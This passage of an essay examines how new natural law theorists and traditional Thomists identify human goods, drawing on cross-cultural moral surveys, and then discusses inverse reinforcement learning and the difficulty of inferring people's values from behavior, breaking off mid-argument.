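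Russell Hittinger thinks new natural law theorists cannot postpone the study of human nature. In *A Critique of the New Natural Law Theory*, he argues that their theory fails because it neglects metaphysics and philosophical anthropology, the study of what human beings are, and so cannot show how or why nature should guide what people do. Murray quotes his complaint that it "strains credibility" to offer a theory of practical reason while disclaiming knowledge of what it is to be human. Hittinger later said that Grisez seemed to have pulled the basic goods out of thin air.

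Murray gives the familiar answer that most people know the first principles of natural law without any philosophy of nature. He adds that requiring this philosophy only of theorists does not help, because they learn that health is good in the same way as everyone else. This is a good reply if Hittinger is asking how people know the goods, but Hittinger can also be understood as asking how human nature explains them. Although a farmer does not have to explain how human nature makes friendship good, a philosopher who says that it does should be able to.

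Grisez's reply, *A Critique of Russell Hittinger's Book* (1988), mostly corrects what he considers misreadings. For example, Hittinger says Grisez uses "tendencies" as another name for the goods, but Grisez uses it for the appetites that point toward them. Murray thinks Hittinger raises important questions but agrees that he is often inaccurate and unfair.

Grisez also answers the general charge by saying that Hittinger assumes, without arguing for it, that a natural law theory must first describe nature theoretically and then show that it is normative. Grisez rejects this for the reason he and his colleagues had given in 1987, that theoretical premises alone never yield a practical conclusion. He denies that he neglects human nature, and in *Some Critical Notes on Russell Hittinger's Book* (Grisez, 1988) he says that he has no objection to a theoretical account of it. In the published reply,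 he quotes an earlier article of his, which says that the ultimate end people ought to seek is "predetermined by the nature of man" and by their place in reality.

That last statement clearly makes goods depend on human nature for their existence. It refutes the suggestion that Grisez leaves people to invent their own ends, but it does not explain how human nature determines what they should seek, and Hittinger could fairly ask for that explanation. As Oderberg rightly says, the new theory has an implicit, partly worked-out ontology, or account of what exists, but starts from the acting person instead of the world. Grisez conceded that Hittinger's book raised some interesting questions that deserved a more constructive response than he gave in his article.

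### Religion as the test case

According to Grisez, Hittinger pays special attention to religion because he thinks the theory's failure there exposes its underlying incoherence. Grisez counts religion among the self-evident goods and describes it as harmony with a more-than-human source of reality, meaning and value. Hittinger contrasts this with Aquinas, who first argued that God exists, governs the world and is the final end of human nature, and only then explained why people should honor God. Hittinger says Aquinas needed a "massive amount of philosophical work" to establish even this much about religion.

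Hittinger thinks Grisez's own philosophy of God is not enough to replace this work. Grisez argues for an uncaused cause but holds that people can know very little about what it is in itself. Hittinger doubts that anyone could have a reason to seek harmony with something so obscure. He concludes that Christian faith supplies the attraction and the content of religion in Grisez's system, and accuses Grisez of fideism, the view that religious belief rests on faith without support from reason. He also asks how Grisez could show that Aztec sacrifice or a drug-induced trance is a poor form of religion, other than by objecting to it morally.

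Grisez replies by comparing religion to health. Everyone can see that health is worth protecting, but people need medicine to find out what makes them healthy. Similarly, he says, people can see that harmony with the source of reality would be good, and can then use metaphysics, anthropology and theology to judge whether a particular religion offers it. He denies that this depends on Christian faith. He believes people can know God by reason, and that an unbeliever who recognized a divine command could conclude from moral principles that he ought to obey it. Christians describe the good of religion more fully, but he thinks it is the same good other people seek.

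This is a good answer to the question about Aztec sacrifice. Nobody expects to learn which mushrooms are poisonous from the principle that health is good. But the comparison is less helpful when someone doubts that God exists, because sick people know that they have bodies, while an atheist does not believe there is anything more than human to be in harmony with. Finnis says that a person who thought no question had an answer would not see knowledge as a good to pursue. By the same reasoning, a person who thinks reality has no more-than-human source will not see harmony with that source as a good to pursue.

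New natural law theorists can say that people must believe in such a source to recognize the good, but do not infer the good from that belief. That may be true, but philosophers still argue about God, so this belief is much harder to reach than the belief that some questions have answers, which every child acquires. Hittinger is therefore right that a theoretical question comes first in the case of religion. He is wrong to extend this to all the basic goods, since people can see the point of health or friendship with only the knowledge they get from ordinary life.

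Murray adds a further complication with the example of a Hindu who prays to Krishna in good faith. The man does nothing morally wrong, but a Christian would say that his beliefs about God are mistaken. Murray suggests that a person may act well and still not fully attain the good of religion, because that also requires accurate knowledge and fitting forms of worship. This gives Grisez a standard other than morality for judging religions, as Hittinger had demanded. It also means that the man cannot tell whether he has fully attained this good by examining his own reasons for praying, because the answer depends on whether his beliefs about God are true.

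Grisez (2001), in *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment*, later reversed the order that Hittinger wanted. He begins with the first principles of practical reason and then explains how they manifest God and give rise to religion. If this succeeds, people do not need Aquinas's metaphysics to have a reason to be religious. But the argument must still convince an atheist that God exists before he has a reason to seek harmony with God.

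## Natural inclinations and the evidence of what people pursue

People pursue power, revenge and cigarettes as well as knowledge and friendship. Both groups of Thomists connect human goods with inclinations, so both need a way to tell which inclinations point to a good. Counting how many people pursue something or asking how badly they want it won't settle whether it is a good.

### Inclination, desire, habit and common behavior

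An observer could easily confuse a natural inclination with a strong desire, a learned habit, or a common pattern of behavior, because a researcher who logged a man's meals would record all four as eating. The human body tends to nourish itself, which is a natural inclination in Aquinas's sense. A man with a high fever still has this inclination, although the thought of food disgusts him. When he is well, he sometimes feels a strong desire for potato chips right after a large dinner. He gets hungry at noon because his school served lunch then, which is a learned habit. Like most people in his country, he eats too much salt, which is only a common pattern of behavior.

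We can't draw these distinctions by separating innate from learned behavior. Children have to be taught to read, even though reading serves their natural curiosity better than almost anything else, while toddlers grab other children's toys without being taught.

Traditional Thomists call an inclination natural if it follows from what human beings are. Grisez and colleagues start with more mixed data for practical insight, which include emotional responses such as aversions. They can't assume that each response has a basic good as its object, so a person still has to see which objects give a reason to act.

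In 1986 the Thomist philosopher Douglas Flippen accused Grisez and Finnis of letting the inclinations that people share everywhere determine what is good. Grisez replies in *Natural Law and Natural Inclinations* that "not everything anyone chooses to pursue" is the object of a self-evident principle, and that neither he nor Finnis ever called honor, wealth, pleasure or power a basic good. Finnis had already said in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* that some urges match no basic good, such as the urge to take more than one's share or to be cruel for no reason. It didn't matter to his argument how common or intense these urges were, because he was not deriving the goods from inclinations.

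This answers Flippen's objection, but it relies entirely on the insight to separate basic goods from the other things people pursue. The hard cases test whether there is a reason for the exclusions or whether the theorists are only leaving out what they dislike.

### Power and prestige

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people seem to be directed toward power and prestige at least as much as toward beauty or speculative knowledge. Natural law theorists leave power and prestige off their lists of basic goods, though Aristotle apparently gave them a place in the good life.

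New natural law theorists exclude power from the basic goods because they think it is useful only for getting other things. A mayor who wants another term will usually say that she wants to build houses or keep taxes down. Grisez and colleagues likewise claim that people who want to win always care more about the benefits they hope to get from winning than about winning itself.

The last answer to a series of "why?" questions doesn't always name a basic good. A retired general might miss being obeyed, although there is nothing he still wants done, and have no further reason for wanting to command people again. If basic goods are whatever people name when they run out of further reasons, command is a basic good for him. Grisez and colleagues can reply that only a feeling moves the general, as it moves the three-year-old at the cookie jar. That may be true, but then someone has to judge whether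 the last answer names a reason or a feeling, and people who disagree about power will disagree about that too.

Prestige is easier to exclude. A chemist who wins a prize for results she secretly copied has all the prestige she wanted, but most people in her position would rather have made the discovery. They want others to admire them for being good at something. Prestige therefore seems to depend on other goods, much as self-respect does in the 1987 account.

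Traditional Thomists can look for a reason in human nature. One candidate is that human beings could not all have power over others at once, since a general can command only if other people obey. One person's knowledge, by contrast, takes nothing from her neighbor's. If a human good is something that completes human beings as such, we would expect them all to be able to share in it. This reason doesn't rely on a prior list of goods, but it does assume that what completes one person can't require another's subjection, which an admirer of conquerors would deny.

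According to the encyclopedia, Stephen Brock doubts that the objection from power and prestige has much force. On his reading, the inclinations Aquinas has in mind follow from reason's grasp of the good, so a raw craving for power would not be one of them. But this reading also means that nobody can discover a good by noticing an inclination toward it.

### Pleasure

Grisez and colleagues hold that when people deliberately choose to eat, they can do so only for the sake of basic goods such as life and fellowship. But someone alone in a kitchen after lunch may eat a ripe peach because it will taste good, with no noticeable benefit to her health or friendships. Grisez and colleagues could answer that tasting the peach is a small aesthetic experience, since their category of knowledge and aesthetic experience includes whatever intensely engages people's capacities to know and to feel. However,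 many other pleasures would then qualify too, and the theory would include much of what it had excluded as pleasure.

In his reply to Flippen, Grisez says that the feeling that comes with a good can attract people on its own, but that only the whole good perfects them. This is convincing when someone has the feeling without the rest of the good. If a drug gave a student the thrill of understanding a proof without the understanding, she would have a poor substitute for what she wanted.

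Pain is a harder case, because a patient with a broken leg who asks for morphine wants relief, and relief doesn't look like one part of some larger good. Besides the appeal to inner peace, the encyclopedia mentions another reason for leaving the absence of pain off the list, which is that it does not complete or fulfill human nature. A traditional Thomist can derive this directly from the definition of good as completion, so the exclusion is principled, but it makes the patient's request harder to explain. The Thomist has to say that pain is bad because it interferes with something else, such as sleep or thought, and this seems strained for a few seconds of agony in a dentist's chair.

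### Learning to enjoy something harmful

Suppose a boy's older brothers laugh and give him sweets whenever he torments the family dog. By the age of ten he enjoys tormenting the dog even without the sweets. He now has a strong desire and a settled habit, and if other families in the village raise their sons the same way, the behavior is also common.

New natural law theorists can't dismiss the boy's enjoyment on the grounds that his brothers conditioned him to feel it, because Finnis holds that the psychological origin of curiosity has no bearing on whether knowledge is worth having. Many children also come to love the piano through praise and treats. The harm to the dog explains why the habit is wrong, but it doesn't settle whether the boy gets anything good out of it.

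They can say that the boy does get something, his brothers' company and perhaps some skill at cornering an animal, but that the dog's suffering adds nothing to either. Grisez offers a further test when he corrects Hittinger's account of his view of goodness. He quotes his own earlier statement that "not every fulfillment of potentialities is good", and says that goodness lies in realizing them in a way that leaves a person open to further and fuller realization. Practicing the piano passes this test because it prepares a person to play more music. Tormenting the dog fails because it teaches the boy to ignore signs of distress, which he will need to notice if he is to have friends. Smoking also fails because it trains a taste while damaging the lungs.

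Grisez's test gives a better reason for exclusion than anything the new theory offers against power or pleasure. But applying it takes knowledge of how human capacities help or hinder one another, which is roughly what traditional Thomists say people need. Oderberg argues that people can't tell true inclinations from false ones without some knowledge of human nature. The boy is a good example, because he can't find the fault in his enjoyment by attending to how worthwhile it seems to him. Grisez could say that the test only explains what a person with sound insight already sees. But the boy lacks that insight, so anyone who wants to correct him will have to use the test as an argument.

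### What surveys of cultures are for

Finnis begins Chapter IV of his 1980 book with a survey of human cultures, in answer to people who assume that cultures value such different things that no practical principle could be self-evident. Drawing on studies that compare many societies, he reports that all of them accept self-preservation as a proper motive and permit killing only with some fairly definite justification. All of them restrict sex in some way. They teach their young about more than practical matters, know friendship, have some idea of property, play, treat their dead differently from rubbish, and respect powers they regard as superhuman. Finnis offers the survey to remind readers of what might be worth pursuing, and doesn't infer from it that any of these things is good.

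In 1987 Grisez and colleagues gave such studies a larger part in the dialectical defense of their list. They say that psychology and anthropology, taken together, give evidence of natural inclinations that match the list, such as those toward survival, learning, skilled work, friendly relations and inner order, though they consider some theories, including Freudian psychology and behaviorism, very inadequate. The data therefore support accepting the list, although the practical principles don't depend on the data.

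Grisez and colleagues also argue from the fact that anthropologists can study every culture. An anthropologist arriving in an unfamiliar village can look for how people there stay alive, pass on knowledge and settle quarrels. Grisez and colleagues think that basic goods common to all cultures explain how this is possible, and that it would be inexplicable if culture conditioned all human values. That conclusion is too strong, because shared bodies and shared problems might be enough to explain it. Any group whose members need food and have helpless infants will do things that a visitor can recognize. The argument is stronger for activities such as games, which a visitor might not recognize as games without some idea of what people get out of playing.

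Hittinger objected to this use of evidence. If the goods are self-evident and everyone knows them, he wrote, nobody has explained why we should "consult anthropological surveys to be reminded of them". He took the appeal to surveys as a sign that Grisez could not consistently rely on insight.

Grisez replies that he is answering two questions: how people first come to know the practical principles, and how a theorist identifies the basic goods. Both presuppose that people already know the goods in practice. Surveys belong to theoretical reflection, which can explain the principles and indirectly defend them but can't establish them. Similarly, a taxi driver who knows her city might need a map to list every street, but not to drive home.

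This removes the inconsistency but leaves open how strong the evidence is. If the data support the list, different data would presumably have counted against it. Yet Finnis says that facts about people's inclinations have no bearing on whether knowledge is worth having. New natural law theorists can reconcile these claims by distinguishing the truth of a principle from how widely people grasp it. In his 1965 article, Grisez says that the precepts Aquinas mentions are self-evident to everyone. A society with no interest in knowledge would be evidence against that claim, but not against the claim that knowledge is good.

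We can't use the surveys to choose the items on the list either. Studies of human behavior also document rivalry, revenge and the pursuit of rank, which Grisez and colleagues leave out of their summary of the inclinations. They may be right to leave these out, but they must be relying on something other than the data.

### Learning the goods through social life

Some natural law theorists think social life plays a larger part in how people come to know the natural law. The encyclopedia describes three such accounts.

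Alasdair MacIntyre argues that the first precepts of natural law are the rules that make it possible for people to inquire together into what is good. Suppose a village has to decide whether to dam its river. If the people who want the dam lie to the others or threaten them, the village can't find out whether the dam would be good for it. On his account, people learn the precepts by learning which relationships allow them to pursue common goods together. Shared inquiry is a plausible source of rules against violence and deceit, but it yields rules for partners in the inquiry, not a list of goods. It also matters a great deal who counts as a partner, because a slaveholding village could follow the rules scrupulously among its free members.

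Jean Porter thinks that our knowledge of natural law develops through history, and that we can find "starting points" for assessing proposed norms by closely studying the kinds of social structure found in different cultures. Someone comparing how societies raise children, for example, would find many kinds of household but no society that leaves infants to look after themselves. This is only a starting point because it doesn't show whether any particular kind of household is fair to the women or children in it.

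Jonathan Crowe thinks people come to know natural law by interpreting human practices, a task that takes generations and that nobody will finish. An interpreter asks why a practice makes sense to the people who take part in it, and might explain funerals by the value of friendship or family. This view explains well why lists of goods keep changing. But an interpreter also has to decide which practices show people pursuing a good and which show them making a mistake. A funeral and a duel may both express something the participants care about deeply, so the interpreter needs some idea of what is worth caring about to treat them differently.

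Cultural evidence matters more for Porter and Crowe, who use it to learn what the natural law requires, than for Grisez, who uses it to defend principles that people already know.

### What sixty societies praise

Anthropologists and philosophers have recently tried to measure moral agreement. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behavior: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property.

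They used a standard sample of 60 societies from a large archive of ethnographies, which are detailed accounts of particular societies, mostly by anthropologists. The archive had at least 1,200 pages on each society in the sample, and a trained ethnographer who could work in the local language had lived in each for more than a year. Their searches for passages about ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the researchers coded every paragraph for whether people regarded any of the seven behaviors as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two thought relevant, and the three discussed their disagreements until they had resolved them all.

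Of the 962 observations of moral approval or disapproval, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Most of the behaviors appeared in most of the societies, and no region differed significantly from the others.

The figure of 961 out of 962 is weaker evidence than it looks. The coding rules counted the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, so an ethnographer's choice of words could produce a positive result. Before they discussed their disagreements, the coders agreed only moderately overall, and poorly about fairness, because the third coder had counted every kind of sharing. But if many societies condemned helping relatives or returning favors, even strict coding would probably have turned up more disapproval, so the study is good evidence that few do.

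In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the work to 256 societies, including the original 60. They listed words for each of the seven values, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and had a computer count them in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive had labeled as being about ethics. Regions differed only slightly in how often these words appeared. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each value.

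| Value | Hand coding, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Bravery (word counts add generosity) | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Respect for superiors | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The word counts overestimate how often most of the values appear, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. They checked the method on 2,436 paragraphs that people had already coded by hand, of which 138 were about family values. The method found 110 of those but also flagged 469 other paragraphs. It classified about 80 percent of the paragraphs correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 94 percent. Word counts also don't distinguish praise from blame, since "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same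 score. The study adds many societies to those in the first study but provides little independent support, because the two share an author, an archive and a theory.

Its spot checks of individual paragraphs are more informative. One ethnographer found that the !Kung San of southern Africa had no ideal of bravery in fighting, and that the people they admired were healers. Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and regarded success as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues suggest that in such cases one value is competing with another, rather than the society rejecting a value outright.

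That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Curry and colleagues allow that people will condemn a cooperative act when it interferes with some larger form of cooperation, so a theorist can explain many apparent exceptions after the fact. In a comment published with the 2019 study, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would falsify the theory and pointed out that people moralize things that seem to have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of corpses. Curry and colleagues replied that disgust becomes a moral matter only when it helps solve a cooperative problem, such as protecting others from infection. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a later review, also objects that the theory neglects disgust.

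There are also doubts about the archive. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, warns that research based on coded ethnographies suffers from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories. The warning is not aimed at these two studies, but Curry and colleagues did find more of the seven values in societies that the archive described at greater length.

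### What agreement can show

Neither study was designed to test a list of basic goods. Approval of helping relatives and neighbors fits the good of friendship and community fairly well, but the seven values don't include knowledge, beauty, play or religion. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator on the 2019 study, suggests that morality also promotes ideals of a worthwhile human life. He gives the example of Confucian rituals, which people value partly for their beauty. One would expect to find most of the basic goods among such ideals, which are largely outside the scope of a study of cooperation.

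Widespread approval would not be enough to pick out the basic goods either. Respect for property appeared in more of the 60 societies than any other value, yet Grisez regards wealth as merely useful, and none of the main lists includes ownership. Curry and colleagues also cite earlier research that found 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, but no natural law theorist counts revenge as a basic good.

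Approval is also different from inclination. Moral praise for an act is sometimes evidence that people would not be inclined to do it otherwise. A society may praise courage in battle because most of its young men would rather run away, and repeat its rules about property because people keep stealing.

Agreement about a general value can also hide disagreement about what it requires. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also commented on the 2019 study, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. Both players would have told an ethnographer that they believed in fairness, but the harder worker thought it fairer to divide the earnings by work done, while the other thought equal shares fairer.

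For new natural law theorists, agreement across cultures is some evidence that people everywhere share the same practical insights. It can't be a reason to accept those insights, because it is a fact about what people think. For traditional Thomists, agreement suggests that a shared feature of human nature produces it. But people in every society also face scarcity and conflict, and they might approve of bravery because they have enemies, not because it completes them. However many societies approve of a behavior, a traditional Thomist still has to explain how it completes human beings.

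Disagreement about what is good would affect these accounts differently. Suppose anthropologists found a people who punished children for asking questions and saw no value in learning anything beyond their daily tasks. A traditional Thomist would say that their customs frustrate the intellect, if their minds work like everyone else's. Finnis could say that knowledge is good for them although they have not seen it. Both would have to explain how a whole people missed something so basic, but neither would have to stop counting knowledge as a basic good. The case would be harder for Crowe, who learns what is good partly by interpreting practices like theirs. He would have to find some other good that made sense of the punishments, or else judge that these people were mistaken for a reason that did not come from their practices.

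## Machines that infer values from behavior

Researchers who study what a society praises can ask its members what they mean, but engineers who want a machine to serve people's values often have only a log of what those people did. Estimating people's values from such a log is called reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning in computer science.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical reward, and a machine learns by trial and error which behavior earns the most reward. This suits chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. But nobody knows how to score scrambled eggs numerically, so engineers may instead record people cooking and look for a reward that their behavior would maximize. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published use of this method they know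 of, in Google Maps. Researchers used data from 110 million trips to estimate a function with 360 million parameters for how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on this function improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 percent.

Drivers mostly know where they want to go and are fairly good at getting there. Inferring what people value is much harder when they may be acting against it.

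### States, actions and a rule for choosing

A state is the situation a person is in, such as being at home at nine in the evening with a phone and a half-read novel. An action is something she can do in that state. The reward function gives each action in each state a number that represents how much she values doing it there. The model also includes the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The total value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow. A policy gives the probability that she takes each action in each state.

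Reward inference works back from the policy to the reward. Researchers need a rule that connects the two, because people don't always take the most valuable action. The usual rule makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(b × Q), where Q is the action's total value and b measures how consistently the person chooses what she values more. She nearly always takes the better option if b is large and chooses at random if b is zero.

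Economists have used almost the same rule for decades to estimate what workers want from jobs or how buyers trade off the features of cars. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that economists and computer scientists are using the same model when the settings match. Economists assume that a person always takes the best option but has passing reasons that nobody else can see, such as a headache. Computer scientists assume that she chooses partly at random. Both assumptions give the same probabilities, so no record of her choices could show which is true. The difference doesn't affect predictions of what she will do, but it shows that even perfect predictions can reveal little about the person.

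### Three explanations of the same evenings

Suppose Nora has a free hour every evening and spends it either scrolling through a social media feed or reading a novel. Her phone's log shows that she scrolls on 80 percent of evenings. The odds of scrolling are therefore 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Suppose also that an engineer uses this model:

log-odds of scrolling = b × d + h

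Here d is how much more she values scrolling than reading, all consequences included, and b is her consistency. The third number, h, is a pull toward scrolling that doesn't depend on its value to her, such as the habit of reaching for the phone when she sits down. The log requires only that the right-hand side equal 1.386, and all of these do:

| Explanation | b | d | h | b × d + h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
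| She prefers scrolling | 1 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| She prefers reading but tends to choose what she values less | −1 | −1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| She prefers reading but has a strong scrolling habit | 1 | −0.614 | 2 | 1.386 |

The engineer can't tell which explanation is right, because there is one equation with three unknowns, and a longer log would only make the 80 percent figure more precise. The difference matters to Nora. If she prefers scrolling, a helpful machine would find her a better feed. If either of the other explanations is right, it would help her put the phone away.

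The problem in Nora's case also arises in research on reward learning. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who compare two options without looking at them very carefully. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus the person's attention multiplied by the difference in value. This is the scrolling equation with different names for its terms. Xing proves that if the defaults can vary freely, any set of values can fit the observed choices. Because attention can't be negative in this model, it rules out the explanation that Nora chooses against her own values, but the other two explanations remain possible.

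Uneven attention can distort inferred values even without habits or defaults. Xing imagines three options, with A better than B and B better than C. People choose the better option more often in every pair, but they attend far more closely when they compare B with C. B therefore beats C by a wide margin, while A beats B and C only narrowly. An engineer who assumes equal attention and fits one value to each option will rank B above A, although most people chose A over B.

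### What more observation can settle

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that even if a person always acts in the best way for her reward, many other rewards would make the same behavior best. A reward of zero for everything is one of them, since it makes every action equally good. They suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed behavior better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a usable answer, but it can overstate how much people care about what they do.

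Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the order of the options unchanged. Engineers can remove more of it by watching the same person in different circumstances. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that if we already know the rule by which a person chooses, observing that person in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, lets us recover the reward up to a constant.

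Nora's evenings show how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the engineer pays her to read, and the payment is worth 1 to her on the same scale as d. If she prefers scrolling and tends to choose what she values more, the model predicts that she will scroll on about 60 percent of evenings, down from 80. If she prefers reading but tends to choose what she values less, it predicts about 92 percent, because the payment makes her value reading even more. The experiment can distinguish these explanations only if the engineer assumes that Nora values being paid. If she dislikes money, so that the payment is worth -1 to her, the second explanation also predicts 60 percent.

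The payment also doesn't separate preference from habit, since a woman who prefers reading but has a strong scrolling habit will scroll on 60 percent of evenings as well. The engineer could keep the phone in a kitchen drawer. If this removes the habit and changes nothing else, a woman who prefers scrolling will still scroll on 80 percent of evenings, and one who prefers reading on only 35 percent, which would be good evidence of what each prefers. But walking to the kitchen is a nuisance, and the engineer has to assume that it is too small a nuisance to explain a drop in scrolling.

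Economists often fix the reward of one action in advance, which Kang calls the anchor-action assumption. This is reasonable for predicting how people will respond to a new tax. Rawat and Rust describe a study of the Danish car market that estimated what buyers wanted under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used the estimates to predict what would happen under different taxes. A mistaken anchor may have little effect on such a forecast, but it matters more to an engineer who wants to know what someone cares about.

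### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere, is not enough to infer the values of people who are imperfectly rational. They split a person into a reward function, which represents her values, and a planner, which turns those values into behavior and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behavior. Their first result is that any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because some planner always connects the two. They prove this by defining a planner that produces the observed behavior no matter what the reward is.

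They then measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

1. The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
2. She values exactly the actions she takes, at the moment she takes them, so she never makes a mistake.
3. She disvalues exactly the actions she takes, and always does what she disvalues most.

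None of these explanations describes a recognizable human being. A sensible account of someone's values has to include her biases and their strength. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected their offers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation with these details needs a longer program than one in which every action achieves what the person wants.

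They also showed that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behavior unchanged and adds very little to the program. The explanation that Nora chooses against her own values is an example of this reversal. A complete reversal changes the sign of everything she cares about, which also explains how she could dislike money in the payment experiment.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about reversal for programming languages in which adding a minus sign makes a program only slightly longer. They conjecture that every sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, and support this with evidence that human judgments of rationality are variable and intricate. The reversal result alone is enough to show that an engineer can't use simplicity to determine whether Nora likes what she pursues. They conclude that engineers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards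 are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior, and that nobody can get these from observation alone.

### Changing preferences and imperfect models

Skalse and Abate (2024) make these limits more exact in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, which considers people whose preferences change over time. In their example, joining a gym has a value of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. The person divides a reward one step away by two, and a reward two steps away by three. Before joining, she values the plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she joins. After joining, exercising counts for the full −16 and the benefits for only 15, so she goes home.

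An observer could say that she values fitness but is weak-willed, or that she values ease but is bad at predicting her own behavior. Skalse and Abate prove that, for people who discount in this way, even unlimited data generally leave the reward too uncertain to determine what they would do if they weighed the future consistently. An adviser would need that information to help her follow through on her considered plans.

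In a longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that any rule linking values to behavior will be partly wrong, because a complete one would require answers to most of the main questions of psychology. They also cite experiments in which a mistaken rule led to large errors about the reward and a better rule reduced them. So an engineer who knows that people discount the future steeply will do better than one who ignores it, even if neither model is exact.

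Many researchers therefore add what they know about human weakness by hand. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns learning from people's ratings, treats a person's bias as dependent on the response they are judging and adjusts the consistency parameter accordingly. Such adjustments can make inferences more accurate, but someone must first decide which judgments are biased.

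Lazzati and Metelli (2025) take a more cautious approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They keep every reward that fits the evidence (the "feasible set") and choose whatever does best in the worst case across that set. Suppose an engineer wants a single estimate of how much Nora prefers scrolling, and only the three explanations in the table are possible. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is zero, halfway between 1.386 and −1.386. This treats her as indifferent, which is false under all three explanations. Lazzati and Metelli note that a cautious answer can fall outside the feasible set like this. They also measure how large the remaining error could be, so the engineer at least learns that the phone log is useless for this purpose.

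### When engagement and considered preference diverge

Social media companies face Nora's case on a huge scale, because they rank posts largely by predicting what users will click, answer or linger over. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this gives people what they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and reported whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

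Overall, participants rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent political tweets. The political tweets it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm was on. An observer who relied on time spent would have concluded that users preferred all of the algorithm's choices, including the political tweets.

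These differences are modest, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. But for political tweets, people gave their attention to things they would rather not see, as the habit explanation of Nora's evenings would lead us to expect. Engagement still has some value as evidence, since the two measures agreed slightly for tweets as a whole.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by what people said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. People's considered preferences can therefore be partisan too, and someone who thinks understanding one's opponents is good has reason to object to both rankings.

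*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a machine might even get the direction of a preference wrong. The study compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in posts in their feeds. Users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those in the posts the algorithm promoted from the same accounts. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well. Replies matched them only slightly for Republicans, at 0.06, and not at all for Democrats, at −0.07.

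Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts because they disagree with them. According to documents the company released in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user argues with posts she finds offensive and the algorithm counts each reply as a sign of interest, it will show her more such posts. Her behavior then resembles a negative b, because the less she values a post, the more interest the algorithm infers. The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. In their replication, the match between the algorithm and Republicans' values was slightly positive, at 0.04, though the match for Democrats was again negative.

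### From what people value to what is good

Suppose that engineers solved all these problems and could read Nora's values exactly. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that they still would not know what a machine ought to do. The word "values" can mean what people care about, which researchers can study by observation, or ethical principles, which they can't. With the reply to an obvious objection included, the argument goes as follows:

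1. A record of human behavior and preferences contains only descriptive statements.
2. Descriptive statements alone never support a conclusion about what is right.
3. No such record can therefore support an ethical principle by itself.
4. A designer could add the premise that machines ought to have the values we observe in people.
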